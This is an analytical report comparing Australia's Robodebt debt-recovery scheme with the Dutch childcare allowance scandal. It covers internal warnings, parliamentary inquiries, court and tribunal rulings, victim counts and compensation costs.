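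*Omzien in verwondering* (2019), the interim advice of Donner's committee (the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen), described what had happened as "institutional bias". Staff presumed that the parents had committed fraud because their names were in the CAF 11 file, not because of anything they had done. They searched for the smallest fault and used it to cancel all or part of a claim. Managers then wrote this approach into work instructions, and staff who knew the instructions but not the reason for them no longer distinguished honest parents from dishonest ones.

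Human review is meant to catch innocent explanations, but these officials were looking for grounds to refuse, so having a person read the file was not enough.

The same thing happened to the clients of other agencies. Senior tax officials called the group approach "80/20" because they expected 80 per cent of the parents to be in the wrong, but they had no figures to support this. Even if that ratio had held for the 232 families in CAF 11, about 46 of them would have been innocent. In 2015 the officials noted that they should raise the dilemma with ministers. The item stayed on their list for a long time and then disappeared, and van Dam's committee found no sign that anyone had acted on it.

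Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for childcare policy, planned something similar in late 2013. They wanted to force bad agencies out of business by stopping the allowances of clients with faulty paperwork, which would cut off the agencies' income. They called these clients "fraudulent parents", although they wrote that most agencies and parents had something wrong in their contracts or timesheets. The minister, Lodewijk Asscher, approved the project but later testified that he had not realised it would work largely through the parents' finances.

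### The label of intent or gross negligence

The tax office would automatically offer the mother in the example 24 equal instalments of €450. If she could not afford that, she could ask for a personal payment plan. The tax office would then base the monthly sum on what she could pay and stop actively collecting any remainder after two years. For another three years, it could still deduct money from her allowances and tax refunds.

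The Dutch tax authority refused parents a personal payment plan if it thought their debt had arisen through intent or gross negligence. These parents then had to repay the whole sum within 24 months regardless of their income, or face compulsory collection with, in principle, no end date. Debt counselling services could also turn away parents with this label.

Staff at the tax office's national collection centre assessed a debt for intent or gross negligence only if the parent asked for a personal payment plan and the debt was above a threshold. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Uw vragen over opzet/grove schuld* (2019), a note that officials wrote for the state secretary, gives the threshold as €1,500 at first and €10,000 later. (The body of the note dates the increase to 2017 and an annex to the middle of 2016.) Staff estimated that they applied that label in about two thirds of the cases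 they assessed.

A debt above the threshold therefore triggered an assessment, not the label itself. But the all-or-nothing approach could turn a shortfall of €200 into a debt of €10,800, which would put the mother above even the higher threshold. A proportional debt of €180 would have left her far below the lower one. Finance officials admitted in the note that the people they assessed were often the most vulnerable, with the largest debts and low incomes.

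The assessment was partly mechanical. The 2017 instruction describes intent and gross negligence as a "grey area" that calls for thorough investigation, but it also told staff not to ask the parent for information and gave them fixed limits to apply. If a parent had claimed for between 120 and 230 hours a month, a difference of more than 40 hours over three months or longer counted as intent or gross negligence. An income that differed from the estimate by at least €10,000 in a single year also counted. Staff did have to check for some innocent explanations, such as a change of address that might have kept letters from reaching the parent.

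Tax officials then adapted a ready-made paragraph to explain the decision. One such paragraph accused parents who had paid no contribution of "gross carelessness", which the instruction equates with intent. The tax office did not warn parents before it refused the repayment plan, and it did not consistently have a second official check the decision.

The tax office could also fine people for intent or gross negligence, but that process required two teams, advance notice and a hearing. It imposed only about 120 such fines a year, against roughly two million repayment demands. The extra work discouraged officials from imposing fines, so the low number does not prove that few people deserved one. The department accused many more people through the procedure with fewer safeguards.

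In February 2016 staff at the collection centre had proposed making the label automatic to clear a backlog of some 7,000 requests for personal plans in six weeks. Under their draft memo, the Belastingdienst's *Versnellingsmaatregelen TG-304* (2016), staff would apply the label "without further check" to all childcare debts above €3,000 a year, except those of clients of two agencies already known to the office. They would stop looking into why a debt had arisen. The memo's author expected more parents to object, so chose milder wording for the letters.

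It is unclear whether anyone put this proposal into practice. The finance ministry sent the memo to parliament only the day after the 2020 committee's last hearing, and the committee could not establish what had become of it. The thresholds the ministry gave in 2019 do not include a €3,000 step. There is firm evidence that a debt threshold triggered an assessment, but the only evidence of automatic labelling is a proposal.

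The ministry later estimated that 25,000 to 35,000 people had received the label between 2012 and 2019. Officials reviewed a sample and judged 94 per cent of the labels unjustified by the standards of 2020. That figure covers cases where staff had not properly recorded or explained their reasons, as well as cases with no clear sign of intent or gross negligence. It is strong evidence that the procedure was unreliable, but it does not mean that 94 per cent of these people had done nothing wrong.

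The label's timing also affected court cases. Van Nispen's committee found that officials considered the label only once the debt was legally final, and that they worked in a different department from those who had defended the debt in court. A tax official could therefore tell a judge in good faith that a parent would get an affordable payment plan, and another official could then refuse it.

### Warnings inside the government

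The Netherlands divided responsibility much as Australia did. The finance ministry ran the payments and the Ministry of Social Affairs was responsible for the policy. This let each wait for the other to act, and van Dam's committee found that both did so for years.

In late 2012 officials advised Weekers, the state secretary for finance, not to reclaim every year's allowance from the clients of an agency called Appelbloesem. Weekers wanted to be more lenient still and collect only the missing contributions. But after the Council of State upheld a full repayment demand that December, the officials changed their advice and he gave way. In August 2013 Asscher's officials told him they considered full repayment a very heavy penalty for parents who had responded to advertisements for "free childcare" without knowing the rules forbade it.

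In 2014 tax officials warned Weekers's successor, Wiebes, that the all-or-nothing approach could cause parents severe financial problems. They had asked Social Affairs to agree that the tax office would collect only the missing contribution. Wiebes supported the idea and was willing to speak to Asscher if the officials could not settle it. The officials reached no agreement, but nobody reminded Wiebes and he forgot about it. Neither minister ever received a concrete proposal for changing the law.

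In March 2017, the official who advised the Benefits department on applying the law correctly gave the clearest warning. In a memo, this adviser told the department's managers that they had made mistakes in CAF 11 and should compensate the parents. The managers decided to investigate the parents individually first, and nobody told Wiebes about the memo. That September, a month after the Ombudsman's report, he told parliament there was no evidence that the parents had suffered unnecessary harm. When he testified in 2020, he called that answer idiotic. Parliament received the full memo only after van Dam's committee had read out the legal advice at a public hearing.

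When Snel succeeded Wiebes in October 2017, his officials told him that the CAF 11 investigation had started on good grounds and that the department had since changed its methods. He treated it as an isolated case. Questions from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws eventually led the tax office to re-examine the case, and on 4 June 2019 Snel learned that the evidence for the original suspicion was too thin. He still allowed forced collection to continue in the other CAF cases until parliament pressed him to stop it in November.

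Weekers and Wiebes blamed a "layer of clay" in the tax office that kept bad news from reaching them. There is evidence for this explanation, although it suits them. Van Dam's committee found that nobody told ministers or top officials until October 2019 how staff applied the intent label. It also criticised the ministers for not asking whether the cases they did hear about were part of a larger problem. Australia's royal commission identified a few officials who had misled others on particular dates. The Dutch committee found fewer such incidents and more people who each dealt with a small part of the problem.

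### What each inquiry set out to do

Snel appointed Donner's three-member committee in July 2019 to advise him on fair treatment for the CAF 11 parents and on how the department could take better account of claimants' interests. Its job was not to establish the facts. It relied on published documents, information from the Benefits department, and conversations with officials, some of the parents and their lawyer. Government auditors were to check the information afterwards. The committee's finding of institutional bias therefore describes a pattern in how the department worked and does not rest on a file-by-file review.

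In its final advice, *Omzien in verwondering 2* (March 2020), the committee concluded that the problems went well beyond CAF 11. Nextens, a Dutch tax news service, reports that the committee recommended investigating another 22 case files to find out whether some 1,800 more parents had suffered the same bias.

Van Dam's committee had to report before Christmas 2020 on what ministers had known, how they had directed the fraud policy and why it had lasted so long. It questioned ministers, senior officials and other insiders under oath between 16 and 26 November, and used its powers to demand documents on two subjects. The committee found that the Benefits department, the legislature and the administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also complained that the government had repeatedly given parliament late, incomplete or incorrect information, in several instances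 because officials wanted a particular legal or political outcome.

The 2024 inquiry examined why this had been possible. It covered thirty years of fraud policy across social security as well as the allowances, and held 40 public hearings in September and October 2023, including some with victims. An election then reduced the committee from eight members to three, who concluded in the final report that government, parliament and the judiciary had been "blind" to the unjust treatment of citizens. They criticised parliament more heavily than van Dam had, since his terms of reference had largely excluded it. They found that MPs had passed poor laws, failed to repair them, and joined journalists in pushing for a tougher line on fraud. The committee warned that the underlying patterns were still there.

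### The law and officials' room for judgement

The inquiries agreed that parents had been treated rigidly, but it is harder to say whether the law required this. Snel had asked Donner's committee how much discretion officials had under the existing rules. In its interim advice, the committee noted that the courts had long upheld the department's strict practice, and that officials gained more freedom to adapt decisions to individual cases only with the Council of State's rulings of October 2019. Those rulings came too late for most of the CAF 11 parents, whose debts were already legally final, so the committee proposed a separate compensation scheme. In its final advice, it listed both harsh legislation and the department's bias among the causes.

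Van Dam's committee called the legislation "rock-hard" and criticised the cabinet and parliament for leaving out a hardship clause and neglecting proportionality. It also found that the all-or-nothing approach did not follow directly from the law. These findings are consistent because entitlement and recovery were separate steps. Officials first decided how much allowance a parent was entitled to. The childcare act set conditions for this but did not require that a parent who missed one lose the whole allowance. Article 26 of the general act on allowances then required officials to reclaim anything they had paid above the entitlement.

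Article 26 would have applied equally to the mother in the example whether she owed €180 or €10,800. The department's choice in the first step raised her debt to the larger sum, and the law then left officials no way to reduce it. A hardship clause could have helped with the second step, especially for parents whom an agency had deceived, but many families would not have needed one if the department had applied a proportional rule in the first step.

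According to van Nispen, the legislature also failed to make clear how officials should interpret article 26. His committee found that the two ministries argued in 2013 about what the article meant and did not resolve their disagreement. The committee thought that parliament had never intended such strict recovery. It quoted Joop Wijn, the state secretary who had defended the bill, as promising to recover money flexibly and to consider what people could afford. But Wijn's promise was about how people would repay, so it doesn't show whether officials could reduce what they owed. The cabinet he spoke for had also rejected a hardship clause.

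On 25 December 2019, the cabinet issued a decree replacing the all-or-nothing approach with proportional calculation. Van Dam's committee pointed out that the government could have changed the rules at any time since 2005. After the courts endorsed their practice, officials believed that only new legislation would allow a milder one, which partly excuses them. That excuse doesn't apply to 2009, when the state advocate had just told them that they could judge each case individually.

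Van Nispen's committee recommended replacing the duty to reclaim money or impose a fine with a power to do so. Officials would have to weigh all the circumstances and give reasons for any decision that imposed a burden. The history of the intent label suggests that they would also need time and information to use this discretion well. The staff who assessed parents for intent or gross negligence already had room for judgement, but they had thousands of requests waiting and instructions not to ask the parent anything. They refused about two thirds of the people they assessed.

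## What courts and tribunals corrected, and what they let stand

Appeals might have made up for the lack of human review in Australia and of discretion in the Netherlands. A tribunal member reviewing a case afresh can ask for payslips that the automated system had not used, and a judge can ask why a missing signature should cost a family a year's allowance. People in both countries appealed years before the schemes ended. Australian tribunal members often ruled in their favour, but each decision helped only the person who had appealed. The highest Dutch court usually ruled for the tax office, and its rulings made the practice harder to change.

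### Getting a Robodebt reviewed

People who disputed a Robodebt first had to go back to the Department of Human Services, where they had a legal right to an internal review by a different officer. Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020), written by two lawyers who later took the scheme to court, describes what happened to their clients. Staff often told people that the department would not reconsider a debt until they produced payslips or bank statements, although many had received the debt because they could not find those records. The department steered other requests into an informal reassessment. Only 1.1 per cent of debts received a formal internal review, according to figures the department gave a Senate inquiry. Many of the officers who carried out these reviews averaged the income again.

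Internal review officers could have learned from the independent tribunal above them, but little of what it decided seems to have reached them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the royal commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling that these debts could not be legally enforced (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal agencies' decisions, made that ruling. It had two tiers, which Kyrou (2024), then the tribunal's president, described in the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. At the first tier, a tribunal member questioned the claimant in private, usually without anyone from the department present. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, partly to protect claimants' privacy and partly for historical reasons. Either side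 could then ask for a second-tier hearing, which both had to attend, and the tribunal usually published the resulting decision.

### Hundreds of decisions that changed nothing

In 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022, first-tier members questioned whether averaging could prove a debt. Some went further and held that debts based on averaging were unlawful. In about 114 other decisions, members accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. The two groups do not necessarily conflict, since an average is reasonable evidence for someone who earned a steady wage all year.

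In March 2017, Terry Carney, a tribunal member who later wrote a 2026 article on the reforms, made one of the earliest and clearest decisions. He had ordered the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions did not answer two of his questions or discuss whether averaging was lawful. Carney set the debt aside because annual pay data could not prove an overpayment in any particular fortnight.

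The scheme continued for another 32 months. A tribunal decision does not bind other tribunal members or the agency in other cases. The department's lawyers read the decisions against it and concluded that they contained no legal error to challenge. The department still kept averaging, on the basis that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. In later cases, it did not tell the tribunal about Carney's decision, although Kyrou says it should have done so under the government's duty to behave fairly in litigation.

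By not challenging these decisions, the department also kept them private. Claimants who had won had no reason to ask for a second hearing, so only the government could take a successful case to the tier where decisions became public. Officials understood this, and in May 2018 one recommendation against a challenge warned that it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and could undermine the whole scheme. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the royal commission's conclusion that the Department of Social Services had been "shielded from the adverse publicity" that would have followed.

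Because of this secrecy, a claimant preparing for a hearing in 2018 could not find or cite earlier decisions against the department. The department had all of these decisions, but the commission found that nobody told the responsible departmental secretary about them, although the secretary had a legal duty to take relevant ones into account. The tribunal therefore worked reasonably well for many of the people who reached it, but its decisions did little to warn the department's leadership.

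### Amato v Commonwealth

In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid filed a case for Madeleine Masterton in the Federal Court, which sits in public and can settle what the law means for everyone. The department had issued her a debt of A$3,725.04 and a penalty for a period when she was studying and working part-time. Within a week of the filing, it cut the debt to A$602.87. It then recalculated the debt without averaging, accepted the earnings she had originally declared and found that she owed nothing. The government's lawyers argued that the court now had no dispute to decide.

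If that argument had succeeded, the department could have kept the scheme running by cancelling the debt of anyone who sued. The court never had to rule on it, because in June the same lawyers filed a second case, for Deanna Amato.

Amato had worked for a café throughout the 2011–12 financial year. She was full-time until February, when she began studying and switched to casual shifts. From April to June she received Austudy, a benefit for students. Averaging spread her full-time wages into those months and made her income look almost four times as high as it was. The department sent eight letters to an address she had left years before, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). She had stopped claiming and had no duty to tell the department she had moved. In September 2018 it took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87, and she learned of the debt only the following January.

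Her lawyers' court filing, Brumby-Rendell (2019), in *Written Submissions of the Applicant*, shows how the sum changed each time somebody looked at it:

| Date | Amount demanded | What the department had just done |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2018 | A$3,215.38 | Averaged her annual pay and added a penalty |
| 6 March 2019 | A$2,754.82 | Removed a fortnight for which it had paid her no benefit |
| 21 August 2019 | Nothing | Obtained records from her employer and bank |

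Without the penalty, the first demand was for A$2,924.28, slightly more than the A$2,882.20 in benefit that Amato had received. The officer who checked the case in early 2019 found the extra fortnight but left the average in place. The department used its power to get Amato's pay records only after she sued. They showed an overpayment of A$1.48, which the department waived. A later freedom of information request produced calculations suggesting that it had underpaid her by about A$480.

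Amato was still claiming interest on her tax refund, and the court had listed her case for December. Her lawyers began their argument with the wording of the Social Security Act, under which a benefit payment becomes a debt "if, and only if" a provision of the act makes it one. The relevant provision covers payments to which the person was not entitled, so an official claiming a debt needs some evidence of what the person earned in the fortnights at issue.

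The department had no evidence that Amato had earned the same amount throughout the year. The earnings she had declared at the time suggested that she had not, and the department admitted that it had not considered them. Brumby-Rendell added two points about parliament's intent: the department's powers to demand pay records would make little sense if it could rely on guesses, and the act allowed averaging for only a few purposes, none of which applied here.

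The department stopped raising debts on averages alone on 19 November, eight days after receiving these submissions. The government conceded the case on 25 November, and two days later Justice Davies made orders, agreed by both sides, declaring the demand invalid. According to the attached reasons, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, there was "no probative material" to support the assumption of even earnings. The conclusion that Amato owed a debt was therefore irrational in the legal sense, meaning that nothing before the official could support it. The penalty and the seizure of her refund were also unlawful.

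The two sides had supplied those reasons in a joint letter, so no judge had tested them in a contested hearing. They are still strong evidence of what the law required, because the government agreed to them despite having strong financial reasons to resist. Amato's lawyers had also argued that the department could not lawfully make people disprove a debt. The government's three concessions (on averaging, the penalty and the refund) did not address that argument separately, so it was left without a ruling.

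### The class action

A week before the orders in Amato's case, the law firm Gordon Legal had started a class action on behalf of everyone who had received such a demand. The parties settled on the first day of the trial, and Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement in June 2021 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). He called Robodebt a "shameful chapter" and a massive failure of public administration. He wrote that it should have been obvious to senior officials and the responsible minister that many people on benefits do not earn a steady income.

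Murphy counted about 29 tribunal decisions against averaging by the end of May 2017. He thought the government could have spared people much of the hardship by following those decisions or, if it disagreed with them, asking a court to settle the question. This answers the department's point that tribunal members were not unanimous, because an agency that believes the law is unclear can seek a ruling, and the department had many cases it could have taken to court.

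His orders extended the result in Amato's case to the whole class. They declared a debt decision invalid if it was based only on averaged tax data and the department had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount.

A person could still owe money even if the decision against them was invalid. The student in the earlier example who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and declared none of it had been overpaid, even though an average could not prove it. The government argued that it could keep the money it had taken from people like him because they did owe it. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether this was right.

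The class also included people who had answered the first letter with payslips or bank statements, which the department then used to calculate a debt. Their lawyers argued that the unlawful scheme tainted these debts too, since the department would not have had the evidence without it. Murphy thought this argument would probably fail at trial. He approved a settlement that gave nothing to about 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class, most of whose debts rested on information they had supplied themselves. He also doubted that the government had owed claimants a legal duty of care. The court objected to debts without evidence, but it did not condemn the practice of writing to hundreds of thousands of people and telling them to explain old wages.

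Murphy saw little evidence, in the documents he had, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred to assume a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy. The royal commission later published thousands more documents, many of which the government had not handed over in the class action, and two members of the class used them to try to reopen the case. In June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the approval of the first settlement, with the agreement of both sides, and approved a larger one. It covered a new claim of misfeasance in public office, alleging that officials knowingly or recklessly acted beyond their powers and knew of, or did not care about, the harm. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Beach wrote that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, it certainly was by 2017. But this case also ended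 in a settlement, so no court has ruled on what individual officials knew.

### How the Dutch court read the law

Dutch parents who lost their objection at the Benefits department could appeal to a district court and then to the Council of State (Raad van State). The Council's advisory arm had recommended a hardship clause in 2004. Its judicial arm, which decides appeals, upheld the all-or-nothing approach from 2011 until October 2019, according to Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire*.

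The court interpreted the law strictly. It held that a parent who could not show that she had paid all her childcare costs had no right to any allowance, and that article 26 then required officials to reclaim the full amount.

Article 3:4 of the Dutch General Administrative Law Act might have softened the result. It requires public authorities to weigh the interests their decisions affect, and forbids consequences disproportionate to a decision's purpose. But the duty to weigh interests applies only as far as other legislation allows. Once the court had decided that article 26 was mandatory, it did not need to consider whether demanding €10,800 over an unpaid €200 was proportionate.

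Parents tried other arguments, including the right to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. A mother who had claimed for her two daughters' after-school care in 2014 relied on that right before the court in July 2018. The court held that reclaiming the money did not interfere with it and that the convention placed no further duty on the state to protect her (Barkhuysen and Van Emmerik, 2019, *AB 2019/22*).

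Most district judges followed the Council. According to *Mens of computer* (Bolhuis, 2021), they saw little room for a milder approach even when they thought the outcome disproportionate. A small minority, mainly in Rotterdam and The Hague, departed from the strict line, and the Council consistently overturned their rulings. A district judge could reasonably feel that it was not kind to give a parent hope for a few months, only for a higher court to take it away. But this meant the Council heard little disagreement from the district courts.

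The rulings also affected parents who never went to court. In 2019, officials considered whether the department could be more generous to the CAF 11 parents under existing law, and advised against trying. They wrote that the statutes and case law, including a Council ruling from 24 April that year, left very little room to do so.

### The reversal of October 2019

On 23 October 2019, six months after that April ruling, the Council reversed itself in two judgments. In the first, it held that the childcare act allowed the department to base the allowance on the costs a parent had actually paid. In the second, it held that article 26 left the department some discretion over the amount it reclaimed, so article 3:4 applied and officials had to weigh the parent's interests.

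The relevant wording had not changed. In the judgment reproduced by Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) in *AB 2020/86*, the court explained that the large number of cases over the years had shown it how serious and widespread the financial consequences were. This reason is honest but not entirely satisfying, because each file had contained the sum the parent had to repay, and a judge did not need hundreds of files to see that a year's allowance was a lot of money for a low-income family. The court needed many cases only to learn that the harsh results were routine.

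In an example that the Dutch government gave parliament, the rulings reduced a debt of €9,500 to at most €450. The court gave the department 26 weeks to carry out the rulings, and the decree that did so applied from the date of the judgments. Official guidance later gave examples of when staff could reduce a demand, including when a childcare provider had committed fraud without the parent's knowledge, or when the parent could no longer fix a small formal defect such as a missing signature.

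Some conditions for claiming the allowance stayed strict even though there was discretion over recovery. In September 2020 the court held that the childcare act allowed no exceptions to them, and it found no special circumstances that would stop the department from reclaiming the money (Drahmann and Jongkind 2021, annotation in *AB 2021/184*). In June 2022, in another case, the court found full recovery disproportionate (Jongkind and Drahmann 2022, annotation in *AB 2022/313*). A parent who failed a condition could therefore still lose the allowance, but she could now argue about how much she should have to repay.

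### The court's account of itself

Van Dam's committee had accused the administrative courts of neglecting their duty to protect individuals. Bart Jan van Ettekoven, the president of the Council's judicial arm, replied in a Dutch law journal in January 2021. Van Ettekoven (2021) called it unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge the legal work of the country's highest administrative court, but he accepted much of the criticism. He wrote that the court had treated the statute as mandatory until 2019 and had kept to a strict approach for too long. He added that the lower courts had offered little resistance, but conceded that his own court should have done more with attempts at a proportional approach, such as one by the Rotterdam court in 2013.

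At the committee's request, the court then examined its own conduct and published Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021) that November. One working group reviewed the case law and another studied how the judges reached their decisions. An outside committee under Henk Kummeling, the rector of Utrecht University, supervised both. The court said it regretted not reversing its strict line sooner. In a covering letter to parliament, the Raad van State apologised and said that the parents had deserved better legal protection.

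A court that investigates itself may go easy on its own people, and the supervision only partly removes that worry. The central admission is still credible, because the court had nothing to gain from making it. The court also recognised that for years it had failed to see the systemic problems at the tax office. Judges who decide one file at a time see a parent with incomplete papers and a tax office that has followed settled case law. They are unlikely to see that the tax office targeted hundreds of families for using the same childminding agency.

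### Harderwijk

The self-criticism coincided with a broader change in Dutch law. Courts had traditionally reviewed proportionality cautiously, asking only whether an authority could reasonably have reached its decision and overturning those that were plainly unreasonable. On 2 February 2022 the Council abandoned that test in a case about a home in Harderwijk that the mayor had ordered closed because of drugs.

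Since that judgment, a court can ask whether a measure is suitable for its purpose, whether something less burdensome would have worked, and whether the result is fair to the person affected. It does not have to ask all three questions in every case, and it examines a decision more closely when more is at stake, such as when the decision makes someone homeless or affects a fundamental right.

Under this test, the €10,800 demand would have been difficult to defend, because collecting the missing €200 was a less burdensome alternative.

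However, the Harderwijk test applies to decisions in which the authority has a choice. Dutch judges cannot strike down an act of parliament for being disproportionate, and they can decline to apply a mandatory provision only in exceptional circumstances that the legislature did not take into account. The new test alone would have done little for the parents if the Council had still believed that article 26 left officials no choice, but the Council had already abandoned that view in its rulings of October 2019. Groen, Huisman and Jak describe those rulings as part of a "turn" in Dutch administrative law, to which the parliamentary report and the courts' reviews of their own conduct also contributed.

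### Who reaches a judge

Robodebt ended nine months after Masterton filed the first test case. The government had no good legal defence for averaging, so the main obstacle had been getting the question before a court that could settle it for everyone. An earlier test case, or a published tribunal decision that other claimants could use, might have ended the scheme in 2017. In the Netherlands, cases repeatedly reached the highest court over eight years. Better access to that court would only have produced more defeats for parents, because the judges read the rule as rigidly as the department did.

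Appeals also depend on people contesting their debts, and Amato did not know about hers for almost a year. She and Masterton had free lawyers who were looking for a test case, but most people had no such help. The 431 critical tribunal decisions amount to fewer than one for every thousand people with an unfounded debt. In the Netherlands, Schuurmans (2021), a law professor who helped supervise the Council's review, was shocked to read that appellants had withdrawn 21.2 per cent of appeals before the hearing and another 5.1 per cent at or after it. Some may have withdrawn because the department gave them what they wanted, but others may have given up.

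For the same reasons, litigated cases are a poor sample of all decisions. First-tier members questioned averaging in 79 per cent of the 545 decisions that Kyrou counts as either for or against it, but that is not the share of all Robodebts that were wrong. People with a steady income had less reason to complain, and people who were ill, ashamed or badly informed may not have complained even when they owed nothing. The department also kept some of the worst errors out of the court record by correcting them as soon as someone sued, as it did for Masterton.

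## Counting the people harmed and the cost of repair

Government records give fairly good counts of the debts and payments in the two schemes, but they contain much less about how the debts affected people's health or families.

### How many people had a Robodebt

Carney cites the royal commission's totals of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people. That is about one and a half debts per person, since the department could bill the same person for several different years. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, an average of about A$3,300 per person.

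Other published numbers differ mainly because they count different things:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 866,857 | Possible overpayments that the government planned to review in 2015 |
| 794,000 | Debts without a legal basis |
| 648,000 | People in the first class action, including many whose debts rested on their own payslips or bank statements |
| 526,000 | People with at least one debt without a legal basis |
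| About 125,000 | People who registered for a share of the 2026 settlement |

The 526,000 include some people who really had been overpaid, like the student in the earlier example who declared none of his earnings. To count them, the department would have to collect the pay records it skipped the first time.

The total also leaves out people who received a first letter, spent weeks looking for old payslips, but ended up without a debt, as nearly half did under the 2017 version of the scheme.

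### How many Dutch parents came forward

The Dutch government counts victims through its compensation scheme, so the figure depends on who applied and what criteria officials used. Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply. By 31 December 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and officials had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's progress report to parliament, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

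About 14,740 of the recognised parents, roughly a third, had failed a quick first check. They were recognised only after a full assessment, in which officials had more information and listened to the parent's account. Another 5,286 applicants gave up after failing the first check, and some might have succeeded if they had continued.

The ministry also knew of 122,715 children who might qualify for a separate payment. They include the children of recognised parents' current and former partners.

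### Children placed in care

By early 2024 the courts had removed 3,104 children from families affected by the scandal, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*. Of the 722 families that had asked the government for help, 30 had gained more generous visiting rights. In 23 cases the children were living at home again.

Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, the first witnesses before van Nispen's committee, lost two daughters to foster care while struggling with debt and severe stress. In 2010 Gerda had claimed for an extra 30 minutes of childcare to make up for an earlier week when she had claimed too little. The tax office treated this as fraud, stopped all her benefits and demanded €1,500 a month, which was more than she earned. Penalties increased the debt from €30,000 to €170,000.

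In a case like this, a repayment demand could plausibly help break up a family. But the 3,104 placements include every child removed from an affected family, whatever the court's reasons, and the number caused by the scandal remains in dispute. Many of the families facing the largest demands had low incomes and may already have been under strain, so some of their children might have gone into care anyway.

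Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing affected families with others that had similar incomes and problems beforehand, and checking whether placements rose after the demands arrived. Even a good comparison would only give an average, so the Deceunincks could not learn from it whether their daughters would have stayed at home.

The government has offered support to these young people without deciding the question in each case. A letter of 25 September 2026, reproduced in 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), refers to a "piling-up" of state interventions that began with the wrongful repayment demands. That wording acknowledges two harms to the same family without stating that the first led to the second.

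### Other evidence of harm

By June 2026 more than 20,000 Dutch parents had claimed for losses beyond the basic compensation, nearly half the number the government had recognised as victims. The largest losses typically involve medical costs, lost income, loss of a home or possessions, damage to a business, or replacement childcare. The number of claims shows that parents commonly report serious consequences, but it is less useful for measuring them, because claimants have a financial reason to apply and officials had not yet assessed most claims.

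The ministry's progress report includes a short evaluation of the first 30 people in a support programme for relatives of recognised parents who have died. They commonly had problem debts, had lost income or could not make ends meet, and some of the families had fallen apart so badly that they had to start again emotionally and practically. The programme is for relatives with several problems at once, so these 30 people are not typical even of bereaved families, and the evaluation had no comparison group.

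Some parents have complained of racial discrimination to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. By the end of 2025, it had ruled on 31 cases and found indirect discrimination in 27 and direct discrimination in one. These rulings are stronger evidence than survey answers because an independent body made a finding about each person. They cannot show how common discrimination was, because parents who suspected it were the most likely to complain.

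AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) report that some people went without food or died by suicide as a result of Robodebt. In an individual case, the person's writings, relatives' memories and medical records may show that a debt contributed to the death. Estimating a total is much harder because suicide usually has several causes, and some people who received these debts were also ill or out of work. Counting everyone who died after receiving a debt letter would include deaths that had nothing to do with it.

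The same caution applies to the Dutch scheme for bereaved relatives, which covered 541 deceased parents at the end of 2025. These were applicants who had died, not necessarily because of the scandal.

### The two Robodebt settlements

The 2021 class action settlement provided A$112 million, on top of the refunds and cancelled debts. Roughly 446,000 people were entitled to a share, so the average was at most about A$250 each.

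The Federal Court approved the second settlement, worth another A$548.5 million, on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. The remainder includes up to A$13.5 million in legal costs. The people who represented the class in court will each receive A$20,000 to A$25,000 for years of inconvenience.

People had to register by 6 March 2026 to claim compensation from the second settlement, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), and those who did not will receive none. The number who registered was less than a quarter of the 526,000 people with an unfounded debt. Some may have decided that a small debt was not worth the trouble, and others may never have seen the notice, just as Amato never saw the letters about her debt.

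Compensation can be taxable, federal agencies can sometimes recover part of it, and it can count as income for someone on a benefit. A claimant could therefore have received A$3,800 from the settlement for a wrongful benefit debt and then had her current benefit reduced because of the payment.

In September 2026 the government announced that it would prevent this. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* explains that the government put the changes affecting benefits first to avoid delaying payments. Parliament passed those changes on 17 September, and they received royal assent the next day, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The government planned to legislate the income tax exemption before the financial year ends in June 2027. Gordon Legal, which is administering the settlement, expected to start paying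 people before the end of 2026.

### Expected savings and final cost

News reports put the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That matches the sum of three amounts:

- Debts repaid or written off: A$1,751 million
- First settlement: A$112 million
- Second settlement: A$548.5 million
- Total: A$2,411.5 million

The government had expected the scheme to save A$1.1 billion. Saying that it cost more than twice that amount overstates the government's loss, because the total includes the A$1.751 billion. That sum consists of money that the government had collected and then had to return, and debts that it had never collected. Refunding A$1,000 cancels an earlier gain but doesn't leave the government poorer than before it took the money.

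The settlements added a new cost of A$660.5 million. Running the scheme, processing the refunds and holding the inquiries added further costs. The government recovered some money from people whose debts were based on proper evidence, which reduces the loss by an amount that cannot be determined from these totals.

### The €30,000 minimum

The Dutch government pays every recognised parent at least €30,000. Under its formula for damages, a parent receives 25 per cent of the amount she wrongly lost, plus €500 for every half-year between the first bad news about her allowance and the final decision on her compensation.

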